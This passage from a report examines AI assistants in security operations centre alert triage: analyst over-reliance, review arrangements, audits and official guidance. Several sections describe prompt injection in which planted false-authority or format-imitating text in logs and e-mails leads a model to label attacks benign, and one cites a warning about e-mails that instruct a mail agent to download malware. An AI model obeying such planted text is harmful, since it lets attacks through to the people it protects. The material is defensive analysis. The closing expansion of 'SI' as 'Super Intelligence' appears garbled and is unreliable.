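Many interviewees also wanted models to give reasons and sources so that analysts could check them. But one said that a model's citations are not always reliable, and another said that a model can argue well for a wrong answer.

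A majority thought models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university's assistant leaned somewhat this way, calling 70 of its 108 tickets uncertain or malicious. Analysts then downgraded 34 of the 70. A false alarm is safer than a missed attack, but people who regularly overrule a tool's warnings may start to do so without checking them. The university study was too short and too small to show whether that happened.

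### What practitioners write in online forums

Practitioners on Reddit describe similar problems. Nath, Huang and colleagues (*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, 2026) analysed 892 posts from December 2022 to September 2025, nearly all from one large cybersecurity forum. Posters generally liked how quickly the tools worked, with 54 positive and 10 negative opinions on efficiency. But 55 of 58 opinions on reliability were negative, mostly because the tools made things up.

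In ten posts, people complained about having to check and correct the output. One poster's team had replaced its older automation with a language model and spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. By contrast, a senior analyst reported that a model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than two, but insisted that people still verified its work. If the two minutes include that verification, people can do little more than read the model's conclusion.

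Posters seldom trusted a model to act alone. Of 47 opinions on autonomy, 41 were negative, and only five posts described fully automatic handling of alerts. One team let a model assess frequent, low-impact alerts and pass only the unusual ones to a person. This relies on the model to recognise unusual alerts, and an attacker would try to make malicious activity look ordinary.

The figures are counts of opinions in posts, not of SOCs. Nath and colleagues could not verify the posters' jobs, and people who write about these tools may be more interested in them than most analysts are. The posters, like the respondents to the SANS survey on misleading AI tools, could report only the errors they noticed.

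### Whether analysts will lose skills

Analysts need skill to recognise a wrong verdict, and some practitioners fear that using an assistant will erode that skill. One of Thurner's interviewees, an analyst, compared the problem to map reading, which fewer people can do now that devices give directions. The analyst expected the problem to get much worse over time and warned that a SOC could end up with a generation of analysts who cannot work without the model.

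Nath and colleagues describe a related problem for newcomers. Many posters expect language models to take over entry-level tasks and analysts to review the output. But analysts have traditionally gained the experience needed to review such work by doing those tasks themselves. A SOC that automates them may eventually have too few people who can supervise the automation.

This concern applies directly to the university SOC because it was partly a training ground. Its assistant took over the searches that new analysts do to learn which system holds which records. The analysts who used it had all worked in the SOC for at least six months, so they had probably learned to do the searches by hand first. Even so, towards the end of the study, one of the main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." We can't tell from this remark whether the analyst chose to rely on the tool or was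 unable to work without it.

Models can also help people learn. Interviewees at two companies said models had made it easier to train new staff or answer their questions. At eSentire, some analysts used GPT-4 to learn about subjects such as authentication. An analyst who asks what a command does gets better at the job by checking the answer and remembering it, rather than asking the same question every week.

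Loss of skill is a plausible concern but not yet an established effect of these tools. The university and eSentire studies recorded how analysts worked with a model, and the interviews and forum posts recorded what people expected or remembered. None of them tested whether analysts could still investigate an alert unaided after months of using a model. Researchers could test this by having analysts investigate a set of alerts unaided before they start using an assistant and again a year later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had worked without one.

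## Review arrangements and safeguards

A SOC that uses a model to judge alerts has to decide whether analysts read the ones the model labels benign. Analysts can work without AI, review every verdict, or read only the alerts labelled malicious while the rest close automatically. The Microsoft trial provides enough figures to estimate how many phishing attacks a SOC would miss under each arrangement.

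### Attacks missed under three arrangements

In the trial, analysts missed 12% of the attacks that the agent had correctly labelled malicious and 46% of those it had wrongly labelled benign. Analysts without the agent missed about 18% of both kinds.

If the agent flags a share r of attacks as malicious and analysts review every verdict, they miss 0.12r + 0.46(1 − r) of all attacks. If benign verdicts close unreviewed, every dismissed attack gets through and the share missed is 0.12r + (1 − r). With an agent that flags 95% of attacks, the SOC would miss 13.7% of attacks (0.114 + 0.023) with full review and 16.4% (0.114 + 0.05) if benign verdicts close unreviewed.

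These figures use a miss rate of 12% for flagged attacks instead of 18%, which assumes that the agent's correct verdicts help analysts. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the table also gives results for 18%.

| Attacks the agent flags | Flagged attacks that analysts miss | All attacks missed, every verdict reviewed | All attacks missed, benign verdicts closed |
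|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| 95% | 18% | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| 80% | 12% | 18.8% | 29.6% |
| 80% | 18% | 23.6% | 34.4% |

If analysts miss 12% of flagged attacks, full review catches more attacks than unaided analysts do only when the agent flags more than about 82% of all attacks. For unreviewed closure, the threshold is about 93%. If analysts miss 18% of flagged attacks, neither arrangement can catch more than unaided analysts do, even with a perfect agent.

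The 80% rows are probably the better guide to the agent in the trial. It flagged all 11 attacks in the original sample, but with so few attacks, its true rate could be as low as 76%. Bono chose 80% for the trial because it was close to Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples. He tested a version from before the general release and expected later ones to be more accurate, so the 95% rows may suit a newer agent.

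Planted text could make the agent miss many more attacks. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority made an undefended GPT-4o-mini label 68% of malicious logs benign. If text in phishing e-mails had the same effect on the agent, it would flag only 32% of attacks. The SOC would then miss 35% of attacks with full review and 72% with unreviewed closure, while unaided analysts would still miss about 18%.

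This last case is only an illustration, because it combines an old model's errors on artificial logs with analysts' responses to a different agent's verdicts on e-mails. But unaided analysts do slightly better than aided ones even when the agent performs much better than this and flags 80% of attacks.

### The case for closing benign verdicts unread

Bono recommends closing cases without review when the agent judges the e-mail benign, as Microsoft's product already does. He argues that analysts tend to agree with these verdicts anyway, so reading the e-mails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

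The claim about protection is too strong. Analysts overruled 54% of the false dismissals, so full review would recover just over half of the attacks the agent dismissed. If the agent flags 80% of attacks, full review would reduce the share of attacks missed from 29.6% to 18.8%.

Bono also concludes that closing alerts without review does not reduce protection, because the fall in attacks caught was not statistically significant. After he adjusted for experience, the estimated fall with an 80% agent was four percentage points, but by a rough calculation the data are also compatible with a fall of about 15 points. One of his research questions was whether the share of attacks caught would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either side of the level without AI, but the trial was too small to establish that.

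The argument about time is much stronger. On malicious e-mails, analysts with the agent spent an average of 2.8 minutes each, compared with 1.9 for unaided analysts. On harmless e-mails, they spent 1.8 minutes, compared with 2.4. The next table applies those times to 1,000 reported e-mails, of which 120 are attacks. It assumes that the agent flags 80% of the attacks and that 80% of the e-mails it flags are attacks.

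| Arrangement | Analysts' time | Attacks caught (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39 hours | 98 |
| Every verdict reviewed | 32 hours | 97 |
| Benign verdicts closed | 5 hours | 84 |

Reading the 880 e-mails that the agent dismissed takes about 27 hours and finds 13 more attacks, or roughly one every two hours. With an agent that flags 95% of attacks, the same reading would find only about three, or one every eight hours. It is reasonable to spend two hours stopping an e-mail that could give an attacker an employee's password, provided the SOC has the time.

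Many SOCs do not have enough analyst time to read every e-mail. Suppose analysts can spend only ten hours on these 1,000 e-mails. Without AI, they would read about a quarter of them and catch about 25 attacks. If the agent closed the e-mails it judged benign, analysts could read all the flagged ones in five hours and catch 84. Bono similarly writes that organisations may previously have found too few attacks per hour to justify staffing this work.

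The best arrangement therefore depends on how much of the queue analysts could read without the agent. Unaided analysts would have to read about 86% of the e-mails to catch as many attacks as they would by closing, unread, those the agent labels benign. Closing these e-mails unread loses some protection if a SOC can read its whole queue, but adds a great deal if it would otherwise leave most of the queue unread.

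Full review might also protect less over time than these figures suggest. The 46% acceptance rate comes from sessions of about 50 minutes. If months of mostly correct verdicts raised it to 80%, a SOC with an 80% agent would miss 25.6% of attacks despite reviewing everything.

Some critics want agents to meet a higher standard before they close an alert. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. Tsegai and colleagues' triage agent, AIDA, has such a rule. It made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The five earlier methods made about the same number of searches in both cases, and four of them retrieved fewer records before a dismissal than before an escalation.

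Only seven of the about 1,017 alerts that AIDA dismissed were attacks. This result supports asking for more evidence before closing an alert, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test that rule separately from the rest of the design. The alerts also contained no text planted to deceive a model.

### Marking text that an attacker could have written

Marking untrusted fields is meant to stop planted text from changing the model's verdict. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels to 15%, but attacks that imitated formatting still worked 17% of the time.

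An attacker facing these tags would switch to imitating formatting, so the agent would flag 83% of attacks. In the illustration above, the share of attacks missed would fall from 35% to about 18% with full review, and from 72% to 27% when closures go unreviewed. The tags would help under both arrangements, though less against an attacker who plants a plausible false story instead of imitating instructions or formatting.

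Pandey and Bhujang also suggest showing analysts which field each piece of text came from, and displaying raw text so that it cannot be mistaken for part of the SOC's own interface. In the Singapore case, the claim that the login was an approved test would appear under a heading such as "browser name, supplied by the visitor". An analyst would then have an obvious reason to doubt a verdict that relied on it. Their study involved no analysts, so it did not test this proposal.

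Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not expect prompt injection to be fixed completely. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's December 2025 warning that language models are "inherently confusable". The NCSC advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". By that standard, letting a model close alerts without review is the hardest use to justify, because nobody checks the verdict after an attacker has manipulated it.

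### Linking claims to the original records

An analyst is more likely to check a claim if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link that opens the exact login record might meet that condition, but a paragraph that mentions "device records" would not, because the analyst would still have to find them. The screenshots in the university SOC were useful because they made checking easier.

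Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC workers and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The study recorded attitudes and did not test whether participants would accept a particular wrong verdict. Still, an attacker who can plant relevant-looking evidence would benefit from their willingness to trade accuracy for a good explanation.

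A SOC could guard against attacker manipulation by restricting what counts as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring a model to cite the fields that support any benign verdict. They would also bar it from recommending inaction unless a program can check the evidence. A SOC could go further and require at least one record that the attacker could not have written. An entry in the company's own list of approved tests would meet this requirement, but a claim of approval in the browser field would not.

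A test of response plans suggests that a program outside the model should enforce such rules. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had models from two companies draft plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC. Adding the same written policy to both models' instructions moved their results in opposite directions. A separate program that checked the plans against the rules removed 466 actions that needed approval and broke the policy. The plans still covered as many of the analysts' own planned tasks as before. The experiment did not cover triage verdicts, but a program could enforce a rule about evidence for closure in the same way.

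The analyst also needs a list of the model's searches, including those that returned nothing, because links to records do not show what the model failed to look up. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for SOC reports, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its items include supporting data and a description of the investigation detailed enough for someone else to review. In the Singapore case, such a description would show that nobody had searched the account's mail settings.

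### Asking for the analyst's judgement first

A SOC could hide the model's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own, so that the analyst cannot copy it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes a person think about the evidence.

The results from other fields are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make separate decisions. But three forcing functions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance. Users often found the most effective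 measures frustrating or cumbersome, so busy analysts might enter a quick guess just to see the model's answer.

The benefit also depends on what happens when the analyst and the model disagree. If analysts can change their answers after seeing the verdict, some will abandon a correct answer. If the SOC sends every e-mail that either the analyst or the model calls malicious to a second analyst, an attack escapes this first stage only when both miss it. Unaided analysts in the Microsoft trial missed 17% of the attacks that carried false benign verdicts. If the agent dismisses 20% of attacks, both would miss 3.4% (0.20 × 0.17). If planted text makes the agent dismiss 68%, both would miss 11.6%, compared with 35% under ordinary review.

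These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that the analyst's and the agent's mistakes are unrelated, and they do not account for attacks that the second analyst misses. The false alarms would also be hard to manage. Among harmless e-mails with correct benign verdicts, unaided analysts called 35% malicious, so a second analyst would have to read more than 300 harmless e-mails out of every 1,000 reported.

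A SOC could limit this procedure to alerts where a miss would do the most damage, such as those about administrators' accounts. In the phishing trial, analysts took about as long with the agent as without it, so judging first would add little time. It would add much more in a long investigation, where an assistant saves time by collecting the evidence. The SOC could reduce the delay by showing the analyst the assistant's records first and withholding only its summary and verdict, although the analyst would still depend on the assistant's choice of records.

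### Displaying calibrated confidence

Many tools show a confidence score next to each verdict. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right. For example, 20% of the alerts given a 20% chance of being attacks should turn out to be attacks.

Even a calibrated score can mislead an analyst who does not consider the cost of mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* sets the escalation threshold by dividing the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. An analyst should then escalate an alert labelled "85% likely to be benign", because its 15% chance of being an attack is above the threshold.

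The researchers tested this rule on a public set of network records, using two conventional machine-learning classifiers. They compared it with an interface on which analysts were assumed to trust uncalibrated scores and escalate only at 70% or above. The rule missed far fewer attacks and greatly reduced the total cost of mistakes.

That comparison used simulated analysts programmed to follow a fixed threshold, so lowering it from 70% to 9% was bound to reduce missed attacks. An additional safety rule escalates uncertain alerts, defined as those with a score between 45% and 55%. The rule could not change any decision here because the 9% threshold already escalates all of those alerts. The study shows how to choose a threshold but does not test whether analysts would follow it. The researchers propose an experiment with people to find out.

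The Microsoft trial cannot show whether accuracy figures help people, because Bono gave the same figures to everyone who saw the verdicts. Analysts also saw a single figure for all benign verdicts, so they could not use it to decide which ones to check.

Separate scores for each alert could provide that clue when the model makes ordinary mistakes, but they offer little protection from planted text. A score calibrated on ordinary alerts may be badly wrong on manipulated ones, as it was for the planted details in Qian's threat reports.

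### Seeding known attacks

Managers could measure their SOC's acceptance rate by adding test alerts with known answers to the queue. They could attach a false benign verdict to a known attack to see whether the analyst corrects it, or let the model judge the attack to see whether the model flags it. Some of the tests could also include planted text.

Measuring how often analysts accept false dismissals takes many tests. Bono's trial included 56 false dismissals, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 46% acceptance rate. A SOC would need about 95 tests to estimate a similar rate to within ten points, and about 380 to estimate it to within five. For a team of ten, 95 tests is roughly ten per analyst.

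Seeding may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People are more inclined to report a target when targets are common, as the letter search at Sandia found, so analysts who regularly see seeded attacks may become more suspicious. That would be good for security, but the measured acceptance rate would then be lower than the rate in a queue without tests. Analysts might also learn to recognise artificial alerts and take extra care only with those.

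Managers who seed test alerts must make sure that none leads someone to lock a real employee's account, and they should remove the alerts from the records that analysts later use as examples. A good result applies only to the kinds of attack that the managers thought to include. If alerts that the agent judges benign are closed unread, seeding can test the agent but not the analysts, who never see the dismissed attacks.

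### Auditing dismissed alerts

A SOC that automatically closes alerts judged benign can still have analysts check a random sample of them. If 1% of the closed alerts are attacks, each check has a 99% chance of finding a harmless alert, and the chance that n checks find only harmless alerts is 0.99^n. For 299 checks this is 4.95%, so the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrongly dismissed attack.

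The number of checks rises as errors become rarer.

| Share of dismissed alerts that are attacks | Random checks for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every attack in the sample. In the Microsoft trial, analysts recognised 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed if they had not seen its verdict, and 54% if they had. At an error rate of 1%, an auditor who recognises 83% of attacks would need 360 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, and an auditor who recognises 54% would need 554. Auditors should therefore judge the alert before they see why the model closed it. They would also raise false alarms, perhaps 125 in 360 checks at the rate of the analysts who had not seen the verdict, and someone would have to resolve those.

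An audit can take a lot of work even when the agent is good. Of the 1,017 alerts AIDA dismissed, seven (about 0.7%) were attacks. An auditor would have to check about 350 of the dismissed alerts, or roughly a third, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these attacks.

A clean audit is also easy to misread. If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen dismissed alerts, makes no mistakes and finds no missed attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dismissed alerts are missed attacks. Among 100,000 dismissed alerts, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,000 missed attacks.

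Random checks are weakest against an attacker who needs only one wrong dismissal. If one of 100,000 closed alerts was wrongly dismissed because of text an attacker planted, a random sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including it. An audit the next month will not find that alert if the auditor samples only the new month's alerts.

Repeated attacks are easier to find. In the earlier example of a SOC with ten hours for 1,000 e-mails, analysts had about five hours left after reading the flagged ones, enough to read about 160 of the 880 dismissed e-mails. If ten of these came from one attacker and analysts recognised 54% of the attacks they read, they would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. They could then search for the other nine. This is a good reason to use some of the time saved by the agent to check e-mails it judged benign.

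A SOC is more likely to catch a single attack if it checks more of the alerts that an attacker could have influenced. Suppose the system records which fields supported each verdict, and 500 of the 100,000 dismissals relied on text that an outsider could have written. An auditor who checked 299 of those 500 would have a 60% chance of including the manipulated alert. This works only if the record is accurate, and planted text might make the model cite other fields. The SOC should still check some alerts at random, because attackers may find ways around a fixed rule and some errors will fall outside the group it expected to be risky.

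### What official guidance recommends

Governments advise SOCs to keep people in charge of important decisions, but are less clear about who should read benign verdicts. The most relevant advice is in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. NCSC-NZ's page for the same document, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), lists the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres as co-authors.

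The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to check AI output against evidence before acting on it and to protect models that read logs from prompt injection. Buyers should ask vendors, "How do you prevent automation bias among analysts using the AI?" and look for features that encourage people to challenge the output. Organisations should also test a tool in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity. One way to do this would be to use seeded attacks with planted text. They should also plan how to keep working if the tool fails.

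The document is less careful about alerts that a tool suppresses. In its SOC example, the organisation gradually gains confidence in an AI platform's ability to suppress false positives, but there is no mention of anyone checking the suppressed alerts. Without such checks, the SOC could become more confident because it never saw the attacks that the platform had dismissed.

The Australian Signals Directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. An analyst can reopen a wrongly closed alert, but only after someone notices the mistake, and by then the attacker may have stolen data that reopening the alert cannot recover. A SOC that treats closure as reversible therefore needs audits or some other way to find wrong dismissals in time to act.

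The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with five agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, is stricter about agents. It recommends using them only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive, and warns that attackers could put instructions in phishing e-mails to make an agent that monitors mail download malware. Sorting routine newsletters might count as low-risk, but closing an alert about an administrator's account probably would not.

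In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. A SOC could apply this by reviewing every verdict at first, then allowing one type of alert to be closed without review after seeded tests and audits had given good results. It could restore full review if those results worsened. The directorate also said people should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions.

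American guidance specific to this use is unfinished. The standards agency NIST invited comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary profile that covers AI-enabled cyber defence. According to the National Law Review, the draft highlights the need for human oversight to keep defensive AI within legal and regulatory requirements. In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments on the project, which it now calls the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence").
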